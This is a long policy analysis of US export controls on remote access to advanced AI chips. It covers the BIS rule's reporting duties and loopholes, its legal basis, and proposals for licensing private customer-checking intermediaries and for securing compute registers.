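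In return for the exclusion, the supplier must report its sales to BIS every month. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), each report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its export classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a supplier that ships on the 30th may have only a day or two to file.

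These reports give BIS a regular record of who is buying what in five high-risk markets. They are still far from a chip registry, because they list the model and number of chips sold but not the serial numbers. BIS could learn that a company had bought 5,000 GPUs in March but couldn't use the report to tell whether a GPU found in Shenzhen was one of them. The reports also cover only sales to American-owned companies, which are probably the buyers least likely to divert chips. For other buyers in the five countries, BIS relies on licence applications.

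### What the rule doesn't reach

The largest omission is the United States. The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips installed in Texas. A company in Shanghai could rent 10,000 H100s there without triggering the rule, although renting 758 in Norway would trigger it. Other laws might still stop a particular customer, such as one under sanctions. American officials can inspect a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Norway, but that is of limited use if nobody has to tell them who its customers are.

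A customer can also spread its orders, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of ten independent data centres. The rule would add the chips together only if the sites were linked. BIS might argue that they were linked if the customer connected them to train one model, but the ten providers might not know about one another.

The rule exempts compute used only in a "commercial recommender system", the software that a shop or social media company uses to rank products or posts. A Chinese online retailer could rent 5,000 H100s abroad for that purpose if the supplier sent BIS the details, including the amount of compute and the checks it had made. A system that generates text, images or other new content doesn't qualify. The exemption depends on what the chips are doing, and a provider that sees only power use and network traffic can't easily tell a recommender from a language model. Katten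 also found an inconsistency in the rule, since one passage in the rule's introduction suggests that data centres serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

### How American law got here

In January 2024, BIS had proposed a much broader check, which would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however small the order. The draft rule covered data centres inside the United States, so it would have applied to the Shanghai company renting chips in Texas. Its section on reporting large training runs carried out President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS has not put the proposal into force.

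BIS took a different approach in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set different limits for different groups of countries. A customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit in the November 2026 rule is less than half as high, but it restricts only what listed companies can use, while the Diffusion Rule would also have limited chips for ordinary customers in friendly countries. After protests from industry and allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. The removal also ended the special approval of data centres as validated end users, and probably the inventory logs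 that had come closest to a register.

BIS didn't replace the Diffusion Rule straight away, but it warned companies about renting to China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement from May 2025. Supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms became a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Sellers had to take the warning seriously, but the policy didn't generally ban such rentals.

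BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) loosened the rules for selling some chips directly to China. BIS can now approve sales of chips such as the H200 case by case, under several conditions. The Chinese buyer must have KYC procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access, a third party in the United States must test the chips, and sales to China are limited to 50% of the volume sold to American customers. The KYC condition requires a Chinese data centre to check its own customers on behalf of the US government, which has little power to inspect it. A data centre in Norway has more reason to check its customers carefully, because it could lose its supply of chips and its own government is likely to cooperate with Washington.

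### Can BIS regulate remote access?

BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the movement of goods, software and technology. A cloud customer receives none of these when it rents a chip. For that reason, BIS advised companies for years that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the new rule as a significant exception to that advice and says it is unclear whether the statute supports the whole rule.

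BIS can reasonably defend the rule, at least for new sales, because it formally requires a licence for the chip, not the rental. Export law has long let the agency stop a sale because of what the buyer plans to do with the goods, and renting them to a Chinese company is one such plan. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls".

That argument is weaker for chips already in a data centre. BIS relies on its regulations' definition of a transfer, which includes a change in an item's use within a foreign country. On that reading, a chip's owner "transfers" it by signing up a new customer, even if the chip stays in the same rack. The 90-day deadline is harder to justify, since many of the data centres it covers haven't changed anything. WilmerHale note that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the required licence would lift.

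BIS's most doubtful claim is that the 2023 ban always covered data centres used mainly by Chinese companies. It encourages those who broke the ban to report themselves. But in May 2025 BIS warned that some of these rentals were a red flag, which it would have had little need to do if they were already illegal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about earlier data centres "contestable". A company that followed the older advice in good faith would have a strong complaint if BIS punished it now.

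Congress has considered settling the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. A Senate version exists, but the Act hasn't become law, and it will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. BIS had supported the bill. Critics can cite that support as a sign that the agency thought it lacked the power, but an agency may also want a clear statute simply to avoid lawsuits.

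The Act matters most for data centres in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* explains that the Act aims to bring some foreign use of US-hosted compute under export controls, and that implementing it would require more KYC checks. BIS would still have to write the rules, including any threshold. Without the Act, BIS would struggle to apply its present argument to data centres in Texas, because that argument depends on an export or a transfer abroad.

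For foreign data centres, the dispute may matter less in practice than in law. A neocloud could win the right in court to keep its Chinese customer, but it would still need new chips every year or two. BIS has much firmer authority over chip sales and can warn individual suppliers that they need a licence, so few neoclouds would risk their supply to keep one customer.

### Duties in other countries

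Few other governments have comparable rules. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would help inspectors check the number of chips, but they wouldn't identify the customers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't require the cloud company that supplied the compute to report the customer.

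American law partly fills this gap because it applies wherever the chips go. A German neocloud with Nvidia hardware has to check who owns its customers even if no German law requires it. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. A data centre that used only Huawei chips would be outside the new control, though BIS has separately warned that using Huawei's AI chips may break its rules.

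### Private companies as gatekeepers

The rule gives private companies much of the work that proposals assign to a compute intermediary. A data centre investigates its customers, and a seller reviews the results and holds the shipment if they are inadequate. BIS sees a case when somebody applies for a licence, but a seller satisfied with the results can usually ship without applying. Lenders may also check, since Katten advises them to examine export compliance before financing a data centre.

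None of these companies is independent of the sale. The neocloud earns money from the customer it is checking, and the server builder earns money from the neocloud. The presumption of knowledge makes it risky to accept silence, but it is much less effective against a convincing lie. The Malaysian shell company set up to obtain 2,400 H100s could probably have produced a plausible KYC file, and a seller that checked the file and found nothing suspicious would have a good defence. The data centre might also look for a less demanding seller, because the rule doesn't define "sufficient" information in detail.

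To buy more chips, a neocloud may also have to tell a supplier who its customers are and who owns them, even though that supplier sells to the neocloud's competitors. As with resellers, an independent body could examine the customer list and report only that every customer had passed. The rule does not create such a body or require anyone to use one, and it is unclear whether BIS would accept the body's certificate in place of the data centre's own findings.

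Each seller keeps a file on the data centres it supplies, and each data centre keeps one on its customers, but no one combines the files. BIS can ask for any of them but doesn't collect them routinely, so it has no list that would show a company renting 700 H100s from each of ten providers.

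## Who should do the checking, and how would they be licensed?

BIS could combine those files itself, or a company or non-profit could do it under a government licence. Either would depend on sellers and providers for information, because no organisation knows both who a customer really is and what its chips are doing.

### Four possible checkers

| | What it knows | What it gains or loses | How far it can see | Who can punish it |
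|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Licence applications, sanctions lists, intelligence | Blame for a smuggler who gets through, little for a delay | Its own territory, and foreign deals its export law covers | Courts and the legislature |
| Chip seller | Chip identities and the first buyer | Loses a sale by refusing | Its own products, often only until the first resale | Export authorities |
| Compute provider | Payments and usage | Loses a rental by refusing | Its own data centres | Export authorities, and suppliers who withhold chips |
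| Independent body | Whatever the others have to send it | Depends on who pays it | Every company required to use it | The authority that licenses it |

The government has some information that nobody else can get. An intelligence agency might know that a start-up's main investor is a front for a Chinese arms maker, even if the start-up's paperwork is in order. But officials have little reason to hurry, because they may have to explain to Congress why they approved a smuggler, but probably not why they kept an honest start-up waiting for three months.

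Sellers and providers can work faster and know the hardware better. Nvidia, for example, already collects data from its customers' chips through Fleet Intelligence. But both lose money whenever they turn away a customer. An independent body starts with no information of its own. Its main advantage is that competing providers could send it their bookings without showing them to each other. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) similarly argues that AI developers may need a third party to pass on safety information because sharing it directly could break antitrust law.

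Other industries divide this work between public and private bodies. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, across three steps: designing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, the facts were expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. The comparison describes what governments do and doesn't measure which arrangement works best.

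By those criteria, customer checks should be split between a private body and the state. Confirming that a company exists and that its directors are real people is cheap and rarely involves secrets, so a private body could do it. Deciding whether a Malaysian buyer is working for the Chinese military may require secret intelligence, and a mistake could be serious, so the state should do it. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees. Leaving routine checks to a private body would reduce that number, but somebody would still have to supervise that body.

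### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way to organise that supervision. They argue that governments can't write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and that the industry bodies that can write them don't answer to voters. The government would instead decide what result it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Clark works at Anthropic, which would presumably be one of the regulated companies.

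To get a licence, a private regulator would have to show that its methods produce the required result. The government would then keep auditing it, and could suspend the licence, revoke it or attach conditions. Because every regulator would have to meet the government's safety standard, they would compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how much safety they delivered.

Hadfield and Clark give the example of testing whether AI models could help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which leading developers had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would judge whether each applicant's tests justified high confidence that a model was safe in this respect, and the criteria would become more precise with experience.

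The model was designed for AI systems, and the example below extends it to compute, using invented numbers. Suppose the government requires every neocloud with more than 1,000 AI chips to hire a licensed customer checker. The checker would have to catch at least 90% of shell companies and approve 98% of honest applicants within five working days. Without the second target, a checker could easily meet the first by refusing everyone. One checker might interview directors while another traces where the money came from, and the government wouldn't need to prefer either method.

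Officials would need to know whether the checkers' methods worked. They could create 50 shell companies and have them apply through each checker, which would pass if it caught at least 42. A checker that catches 90% of shell companies on average would pass about 94% of the time, and one that catches 70% about 2% of the time. To test the keeper of a chip registry, officials could ask a few owners to file false transfers and measure how long the keeper took to notice. These tests are limited because a foreign intelligence service may build better shell companies than the officials do.

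The market also has to be the right size. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government overseeing five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and they concede that competition is hard to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate. Compute has some of this problem because five hyperscalers own most of the AI compute, although there are also many neoclouds and resellers. A checker might not survive losing one of those five as a client, so it would find it very hard to refuse one of that client's customers.

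### Would paid checkers be lenient?

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that competition would push private regulators towards leniency. Companies would pick the regulator most likely to approve them, and regulators would become more willing to approve them to keep their business. The same thing happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities shopped for the best rating.

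Neoclouds would have a strong incentive to choose lenient checkers. At Nebius's October 2026 price, a customer renting 1,000 H100s would pay about $3.2 million a month. A neocloud would gain far more from a checker that approved one extra customer of that size than from a discount on the checker's fee. Even without bribery, a checker that asked fewer follow-up questions would win more clients.

Weil also discusses Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company that people trust even though manufacturers pay it. He thinks this works because toaster buyers are usually the people who might get burned, so they want a serious test. Much of the harm from advanced AI, however, would fall on third parties. The same is true of diverted compute, since neither the neocloud nor its customer suffers when chips end up training a model for a foreign army.

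Paperwork can also be false from the start. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) lists fake compliance audits among the methods that smuggling cases exposed in March 2026. An auditor's certificate is of little use to a seller who can't tell whether the audit took place.

Hadfield and Clark draw a different lesson from the rating agencies, which were shielded from liability for their mistakes and which no government body formally oversaw. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise the company. In their view, both disasters show the danger of a government delegating work without overseeing it.

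Weil replies that overseeing the checkers well takes expertise and independence, and that a government with enough of both would have much less reason to outsource the work. This is a serious problem for AI safety testing, where experts disagree about what a safe model is, but a smaller one for compute. An official who sets up a shell company to test a checker already knows the right answer, and can recognise a wrong one without understanding how the checker reached it.

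Lawmakers are already trying the model on AI developers. According to Weil, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations. A California bill to protect certified developers from lawsuits failed this year. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law that lets a state department approve up to five verification organisations in a multi-year pilot. These measures cover developers' safety practices, not buyers of chips or cloud services, but Connecticut's pilot should produce the first evidence on whether licensed verifiers become lenient.

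### Keeping paid checkers honest

The most direct remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own checker. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of auditors, with firms appointed to each audit according to their expertise. A neocloud then couldn't reward a lenient checker with more business. But an assigned checker also has less reason to work quickly or keep its prices low. As a compromise, neoclouds could choose a checker for ordinary customers, while the authority assigned a different one to every very large customer and to a random 5% of the rest.

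Weil prefers a liability system in which AI developers must carry insurance and the insurer does the checking. An insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay the claims. This would work less well for compute, because a claim needs a victim who can sue. If a shell company rents 2,000 GPUs for a Chinese weapons laboratory, no one may ever be able to prove a loss. Weil accepts that insurance also wouldn't properly price extreme, unlikely catastrophes. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones.

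A fixed penalty for each wrong approval would not depend on there being a victim, but it might have to be enormous. Suppose a careless check saves the checker $20,000 and raises the chance of passing a shell company from 10% to 30%. If one applicant in 100 is a shell company, and investigators eventually discover half of those that get through, each careless check adds only one chance in 1,000 of being punished. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh the savings. Test applicants would reduce the penalty needed. If officials' own shell companies made up another 2% of applications, the added chance of punishment would rise to about one in 200, and a penalty of about $4 million would be enough.

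Revoking a licence is a bigger threat than a fine if the government can realistically carry it out. A checker that handles 80% of all customers knows that closing it would freeze most of the cloud market. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each private regulator's market share and making it easy for companies to switch between regulators. They also expect competitors to report each other for cheating.

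Ball proposes private bodies that would also need government authorisation, but developers could decide whether to join. He would offer those that joined a different incentive, protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. A voluntary scheme wouldn't work for chip buyers, because smugglers would stay out.

### Independent laboratories for chips bound for China

American law already requires chip sellers to use an outside checker in one situation. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS will consider sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case if, among other conditions, an independent laboratory tests every shipment before it leaves the United States. The lab confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has said. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

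The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and not be controlled by a company from China or another arms-embargoed country. It can't own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. It also needs the expertise to measure the chips' processing speed, memory and the speed of their connections to other chips. The lab may test a representative sample, which it picks itself so the exporter can't hand over a few chips that it knows will pass.

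These are sensible conditions, but the exporter still chooses and pays the lab. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, and only a few companies make chips of this kind. A lab might therefore depend on one client for most of this work, even if it owns no shares in that client.

The lab also gives its certificate to the exporter, which forwards it to BIS, and the rule doesn't require the lab to tell BIS when a shipment fails. An exporter with a bad result could therefore try another lab. The damage is limited because chip speed is a physical quantity that BIS can have measured again. A judgement about who controls a company in Singapore is harder to repeat, so a customer checker should report its refusals directly to the authority.

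BIS can withdraw a lab's qualification "at any time and for any reason", and the rule doesn't give the lab a right to hear the reasons or to appeal. After a withdrawal, every exporter using that lab loses case-by-case review until it tells BIS that it has found a qualified replacement. This gives BIS a great deal of power over the lab with almost no administrative work. The same clause would be dangerous for a compute intermediary with thousands of customers, since an official could stop all of them from renting chips by sending one letter.

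### Certified distributors and approved carriers

A lab certificate doesn't show where the chips go after they leave the country. In 2024, Harithas proposed a scheme for that part of the journey in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Harithas, a former Singaporean official and trade negotiator, divided smuggling into four stages, from the first purchase to shipment through other countries, and identified 11 tactics that smugglers might use. He thought governments spent too much effort on blacklists and wanted them to approve honest companies in advance, focusing on "who gets to play" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

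The US government would certify chip distributors, which would have to learn the export rules to qualify. When a distributor sold a server, it would record which approved logistics company would carry it. A digital waybill, the document that travels with a shipment, would replace the paper version, which a smuggler could alter. If the server didn't arrive within a set time, the logistics company would have to tell BIS, which could make a spot check before the server became harder to trace. Export Compliance Daily describes these reports as monthly.

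The best feature of this proposal is that the carrier, which neither bought nor sold the chips, makes the report. A distributor and a buyer who agreed on a false story would need the help of the carrier, which would earn only a delivery fee and could lose its approval.

But the scheme mostly protects chips in transit. The 2,400 H100s that a Chinese company obtained through Malaysia reached a data centre there first, so an approved carrier would have reported a successful delivery. The distributor's certificate might have helped if it had required a proper check of the buyer, which was a shell company. Certification could also drive small resellers out of the market if the training and reporting cost more than their profit on a few servers a year.

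### Approved data centres

The validated end-user programme approved the buyer instead. BIS created it in 2007 so that trusted foreign companies could receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened it to data centres. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviewed the applications together.

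An operator had to submit a list of current and potential customers, details of any dealings with organisations on American blacklists, and plans for physical security, cybersecurity and vetting staff. It also had to explain how much compute each use required. Its national government had to assure the American government that the technology would be safe. If the committee agreed, BIS sent a letter listing what the operator could import and on what conditions. The conditions could, for example, forbid the operator from providing more than a certain amount of compute to companies from countries of concern. The operator had to accept on-site reviews by American officials and report to BIS twice a year.

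In January 2025 BIS divided approved data centres into two groups, "universal" and "national" validated end users. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that companies from the United States and certain allied countries could become universal validated end users, with one authorisation covering data centres in many places. As of August 2026, the guidelines reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* accepted either a record of meeting security standards and export law or a credible plan to do so. Accepting a plan lets new companies qualify, but a well-funded front company can also write a credible plan.

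The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule that ended the data-centre programme, according to BIS (2026). A licensed intermediary could likewise lose its status through a decision made outside the agency that licensed it. Some investors would therefore hesitate to fund a checker whose whole business depended on a regulation rather than a statute.

BIS still approves particular companies. In 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favourable group of countries and created a list of approved companies there, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A* names the first two as the AI company G42 and Core42. Their approval ends after 270 days unless they become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list, which puts the burden on them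 to show that they still deserve it. Even while approved, both companies remain subject to restrictions on end uses and end users.

A validated end user rented out the same chips that it promised to control, so it was not an independent checker. The programme is still a useful model because its application was the most complete of any of these schemes.

### What a licence would have to say

No government licenses compute intermediaries yet, so the terms below are a sketch and the figures are illustrative. Most of the terms adapt a condition from the laboratories, the CSIS proposal or the validated end-user programme.

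| Term | Nearest precedent | Possible term for a compute intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Validated end users disclosed dealings with blacklisted organisations | The intermediary's own owners and directors pass the fullest customer check |
| Independence | Laboratories can't have a stake in the deal | No stake in a chip seller, provider or large customer, and no client supplying over 20% of income |
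| Competence | Laboratories must be able to measure the chips | Pass a blind test with shell companies before opening and every year afterwards |
| Duty to report | Logistics companies would report missing consignments | Send refusals and missing chips directly to the authority within two working days |
| Audit | Validated end users accepted on-site reviews | Unannounced visits, and access to the full file on any customer |
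| Appeal | None in the three schemes | A refused customer gets reasons and a new decision within ten working days |
| Suspension | BIS can drop a laboratory at any time | Stop new approvals at once, and phase out old ones |
| Transfer of records | India's KYC agencies must hand over their records when they close | Keep an up-to-date copy that a named successor can take over |

A rule about where an intermediary has its headquarters isn't enough to make it independent, and such a rule can ignore how good a company's controls are. The November 2026 rule restricts the manufacture of advanced chips for designers that BIS hasn't approved or authorised. Holland & Knight note that a designer with its headquarters in Israel can't qualify as authorised, so it has to stop or obtain individual approval, however good its controls are. An intermediary is more likely to come under pressure from a client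 it depends on for income, and a limit on income from any one client would reduce that risk.

Appeals matter because checkers will refuse some honest applicants. If a checker handles 10,000 honest applicants a year and refuses 2%, 200 companies lose access to compute. Some will share a name with a person under sanctions, and others will have a foreign owner whose documents the staff can't read. In an ordinary market, these companies could try another checker, but so could a shell company. It would be better to share each refusal with all the licensed checkers and give the customer a fast appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision.

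The licensing authority could appoint a panel to review refusals. The panel would have to see evidence that is withheld from the customer, because a full explanation might teach a smuggler what to change or reveal an intelligence source. The customer should at least learn what kind of problem caused the refusal, such as an unverified owner or an unexplained payment, and have a chance to correct it.

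How quickly a checker should be suspended depends on what has gone wrong. In 2025 BIS removed three chipmaking companies in China, including subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix, from the older part of the validated end-user programme (BIS, 2025). The companies had 120 days from the notice's publication before the removal took effect, according to GovConExec's *BIS Ends Export Loophole Allowing Semiconductor Tech Shipments to China Without License*. A checker caught selling approvals shouldn't get that long, because it could keep selling them. But most of the customers it has already approved will be honest, so cutting them all off would be unfair. The authority could halt the checker's new approvals the same day and give other checkers 90 days to re-examine the existing ones, starting with the largest users.

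Another checker can take over only if it has the files. India's 60-day deadline suits an agency that closes in an orderly way. An intermediary that goes bankrupt or destroys its records might not cooperate at all, so a copy for the successor has to exist beforehand.

### One body or several

A single checker for the whole country would solve some of these problems. Customers couldn't shop around, and one organisation would see that a company was renting 700 H100s from each of ten providers. But the authority would have nothing to compare it with. If the only checker took six weeks to approve a customer, nobody would know whether two weeks was possible. The authority also couldn't credibly threaten to close it, because no other checker could take over its work.

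Ball considers it essential to have several private bodies, because nobody yet knows which approach to governing AI works best. That reasoning is convincing for methods of checking, since one company's method may catch more shell companies than another's, but much less so for the register itself. Five competing chip registries would each hold only part of the records, and a smuggler could sell a chip listed in one registry to a buyer covered by another and hope that their staff never compared records.

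The two jobs can be split between one body that keeps the register of chips and bookings and several licensed checkers that verify customers and send it their results. The body keeping the register would be a monopoly, so it would need closer supervision than the checkers. It could be a public agency, since keeping a complete register takes less judgement and invention than finding out who is behind a shell company.

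### National and international licences

Data centres, customers and chip sellers are often in different countries, so a checker may need more than one licence. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to work worldwide and apply for a licence wherever they want to operate. In their example, seven regulators test facial recognition systems for fairness in three ways, and each country licenses the ones whose methods it trusts. A company then hires a regulator licensed in all the countries where it wants to sell. Governments don't have to agree on a common rule, and a small country can benefit from tests a richer one paid for.

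A neocloud in Malaysia with American chips and German customers could hire one checker licensed by all three governments. The neocloud would then go through only one examination, even if each government set its own target for catching shell companies.

Mutual recognition of licences, which Hadfield and Clark mention as an option, can let in weak checkers if governments don't test the checkers themselves. Suppose Germany, Singapore and a third country agree to it, and the third country charges a fee and tests nobody. Weak checkers will apply there and then work in Germany. The third country has little reason to become stricter, because it keeps the fees while the shell companies those checkers miss end up in Germany. Germany could protect itself by keeping the right to test any checker that operates on its territory, and by recognising other countries' licences only if it can see their test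 results.

The United States has another defence, because its export law applies to the chips wherever they go. If BIS refused to accept certificates from checkers licensed by the third country, a neocloud that wanted more Nvidia hardware would have to hire somebody else. That wouldn't work for a data centre full of Huawei chips. Washington would also decide in practice which checkers were good enough for everyone, which other governments may resent.

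BIS's approach to validated end users, in which the host government gave assurances about the data centre, falls between national and international licensing. Two governments can arrange this without waiting for a treaty, and the host government has its own reputation at stake. But each pair of countries has to negotiate separately, and a promise from a government that wants the investment may not be reliable.

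Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global system for pausing large training runs, and they separate setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. They compare these to writing the tax code, withholding tax from wages and auditing returns. Their precedents include the international bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical facilities. Under such a system, national governments could still license the companies that check customers, and international inspectors could test whether those companies did their job.

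An agreement between the United States and China would need checkers that both countries trust, and neither is likely to trust one licensed only by the other. The January 2026 rule requires a laboratory to have its headquarters and premises in the United States, which is reasonable for enforcing American export law. But if each country required a treaty's checkers to have their headquarters and premises within its own borders, no company could satisfy both. The two countries would need a jointly appointed body, or two national teams that inspected the same data centres and compared their counts.

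## How would the records be secured, and who could see them?

Whoever checks the chips and customers will collect information that companies and governments now guard. A thief could use a register with locations to find racks worth $7.8 million each. The register's totals would show how much compute each AI developer has, and the customer files would contain company owners' passport numbers and home addresses.

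Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but a register would be more exact and would include the dates of each rental. If a developer booked 30,000 chips from March to June, a competitor who saw the entry could work out roughly when to expect the developer's next model. Sastry and colleagues note that leading developers have become more secretive about the amount of compute behind their best models. That figure would help a rival estimate the cost of matching them.

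### What could go wrong

The most obvious threat is theft by an outsider. Sastry and colleagues expect a regulator's compute data to attract both commercial and government spies. Insiders are also a threat, because an employee could sell an owner's home address, or leave for a job at one of the companies in the files and take the knowledge with them without copying anything.

An attacker who can change entries may do more damage than one who can only read them. An attacker with write access could mark a stolen chip as destroyed or a shell company as verified, or get an honest company refused everywhere by adding it to the shared list of refusals. An attacker could also make the register unreachable and hold up every sale that depends on it.

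A government might also use its lawful access for purposes the register wasn't meant for. For example, officials could look up which provider rents chips to an opposition newspaper and press that provider to drop it. Encryption wouldn't prevent this if the officials were entitled to the key. Sastry and colleagues instead want legal safeguards, preferably in statute, such as limits on what regulators can ask for, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and a chance to challenge decisions in court. They would also exclude consumer hardware from the register. By their estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were AI chips for data centres, so a register limited to those would have no entry for most people.

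### Who could look things up

OHGOOD sets out four options for who could see its register. The weaknesses in the table are not part of the proposal.

| Option | Who sees the entries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National access | Each government, for chips in its own territory | Nobody can follow a chip across a border |
| Treaty access | Every government in the treaty, for all chips | A leak in one country exposes everyone |
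| Approved access | Organisations that apply with a stated purpose and pass a review | Somebody has to judge the applicants |
| Full publication | Anyone | Thieves and rivals see as much as researchers do |

OHGOOD treats access for national governments as the minimum, because a government could pass a law to get that information anyway. By default, it would publish the full register. Publication would make a dangerous project harder to hide, let researchers study who controls compute, and give the public more reason to trust the register. The staff also wouldn't have to keep the information secure. The proposal's precedents are the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors, and the public lists of internet addresses, some of which belong to military equipment.

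Neither precedent is very close, because a reactor is visible from the air and too large to steal, and a public internet address doesn't reveal which building a machine is in. OHGOOD concedes that a thief might combine its entries with ship, plane and train tracking data to work out when a shipment was moving. It suggests publishing some entries late or leaving out the vulnerable stages, and sharing precise locations only with trusted partners or in aggregate. These exceptions would make much less public than the default implies.

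Publishing serial numbers would also help smugglers. The smugglers who allegedly put copied labels on replica servers needed real numbers to copy, and a public register would supply millions. A buyer of second-hand chips needs to know only whether anyone has reported them stolen. A lookup page could show only that, with a limit on queries so that nobody could reconstruct the list by trying every number.

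Disclosing the records could either ease or intensify competition between rival states. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for the United States to build more. Accurate compute figures might prevent a similar mistake. But a government that learned it was far behind might rush to catch up, as OHGOOD acknowledges. Few governments would want their military data centres in a public file.

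A reasonable compromise would be to publish totals for each country and large company after a delay of perhaps a year, and keep records of individual chips and customers private. Researchers could see who controlled the world's compute, but competitors would learn little about a company's next model.

### Two breaches at identity firms

Firms that verify people online already hold documents like those a compute intermediary would collect, and some have protected them badly. In 2024, 404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses* reported that AU10TIX, an Israeli company that handles pictures of faces and driving licences, had left administrator credentials exposed online for more than a year, which could have let hackers reach those pictures. Password-stealing malware appears to have harvested the credentials, according to SC Media UK's *Identity Vertification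 Service Exposed Admin Credentials*.

The second case involved far more records and no break-in. Bîzgă (2026) reports in *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records* that on 11 November 2025, researchers from the news site Cybernews found a database of about one billion personal records from 26 countries that anyone on the internet could open. It contained names, addresses, dates of birth and national identity numbers, according to TechRadar's *Massive global data breach sees over a billion records exposed*. The researchers believe the database belonged to IDMerit, which verifies identities for financial companies. Biometric Update reports that IDMerit confirmed a potential exposure but said it had found no compromise of customer data. TechRadar thinks the number of people affected may be low despite the number of records.

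Both firms were in the business of checking identities, and both made basic security mistakes. A licensing authority could test for such mistakes cheaply by scanning for open databases and leaked passwords.

Documents can also be stolen through contractors. In 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat service Discord through 5CA, a customer-support contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Discord said the breach affected only users who had contacted its support or safety staff. A compute intermediary would face the same risk whenever a refused customer sent in documents with a complaint.

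### Keeping less, and dividing the rest

An intermediary can limit the damage from a theft by keeping identity files apart from chip files. The chip register would list each holder as a random code, and a second system, with different staff and passwords, would match codes to companies. Someone who stole only the chip file would see only that an unnamed holder had 40 H100s in Norway. This protects small companies much better than large ones, because only a handful of companies could be the unnamed holder of 256,000 Rubin chips.

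Documents are the most sensitive part of an identity file, and the intermediary doesn't need to keep them forever. Fortune reports that a later Discord test allowed storage for up to seven days. Once staff have examined a passport, they could record that the owner passed, with the date and the checks they made, and delete the copy. A thief would then find only a list of results. But an auditor couldn't tell whether the staff had accepted an obvious forgery, and if the United States added someone to its sanctions list, the intermediary couldn't tell from yes-or-no results which customers that person owned. The intermediary would therefore have to keep owners' names and dates of birth even after deleting copies of their passports.

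Usage records can be limited in the same way. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep only the high-level data that regulators need. Sastry and colleagues hope that future hardware will let a regulator receive a single bit showing whether a computation complied, and nothing else about it. Nobody has yet shown that this would be secure at scale.

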